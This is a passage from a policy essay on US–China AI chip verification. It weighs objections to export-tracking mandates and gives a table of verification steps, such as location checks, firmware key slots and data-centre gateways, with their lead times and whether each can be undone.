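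Others think that any American mandate will ruin the chances of a later agreement, but giving up the mandate would probably not gain much trust. China's regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 when no such law was in force, and Beijing held back H200s that nobody was required to track. The objection does have some support. Chow reported that Beijing denounced the chip bills in July, and a Chinese official who has spent five years hunting for American tracking functions is unlikely to welcome a shared one. But the objection is much more convincing for remote disabling and permanent keys than for timed pings, which a later agreement could replace.

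A third group thinks no one will pay for verification technology without mandates. This is partly right, because few customers would ask for it. But Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia gives its monitoring tool away and is setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. Nvidia did this before any mandate became law, although one was clearly coming. Britain's research funding agency, ARIA, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's work on flexHEG without any export mandate.

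The larger difficulty is that a mandate mostly directs money to what a rival needs least. Vendors will fund whatever satisfies the rule, which means location checks and inventories. They have no commercial reason to develop shared signing or protected counters that a Chinese laboratory could accept. If Congress wants those, it will have to pay for them separately. A small research programme in the same bill would do more for a future treaty than a stricter location check.

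### Sorting the steps

Governments don't have to pick one of the four orders and follow it to the end. An interim mandate implemented in software, an open specification and quiet talks with Beijing could all start in 2027, and a joint visit to one data centre in each country would cost very little.

It makes sense to start early on whatever takes longest and to settle last whatever can't be undone. These rules conflict for the chip's permanent keys, which take years to bring into use and can't be changed afterwards. The solution is to begin the design work now but include empty key slots and a way to revoke the vendor's key, so that governments can decide later who fills the slots.

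The lead times below are rough and run from the decision to start.

| Step | Can it be undone? | Lead time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint visits to declared data centres | Yes, at any time | Months | Consent of both governments |
| Location checks in software | Yes, by a new rule or a signed update | Up to a year | A statute or a vendor's decision |
| Factory production counts | Yes, but nobody can easily recreate missing years | Months | Taiwan and other chipmaking states, and eventually China |
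| Central record of chips and users | Not once someone has copied it | About a year | A decision on who holds the data |
| Common specification | Yes, until chips carry its permanent parts | One to three years | Chinese companies being allowed to take part |
| Gateways at data centres | Yes, by removing them | Months for a first version, longer for one that rivals accept | Agreed sites, guards and inspectors |
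| Chip deliveries to a rival | No | Months | American licences, Chinese import permission and checks that already work |
| Key slots, start-up code and counters in new chips | Not after the design freeze | 18 months to four years | A specification, or at least spare capacity |
| Wide use of those chips | Only as owners retire them | Four more years | The new design, and Chinese vendors adopting an equivalent |
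| Joint control of firmware keys | Yes, until the chips revoke the vendor's key | Months, once chips support it | Suitable chips and a tested signing process |
| Binding limits on training | Yes, by withdrawal | Unknown | Political will, and detection fast enough to make cheating unattractive |
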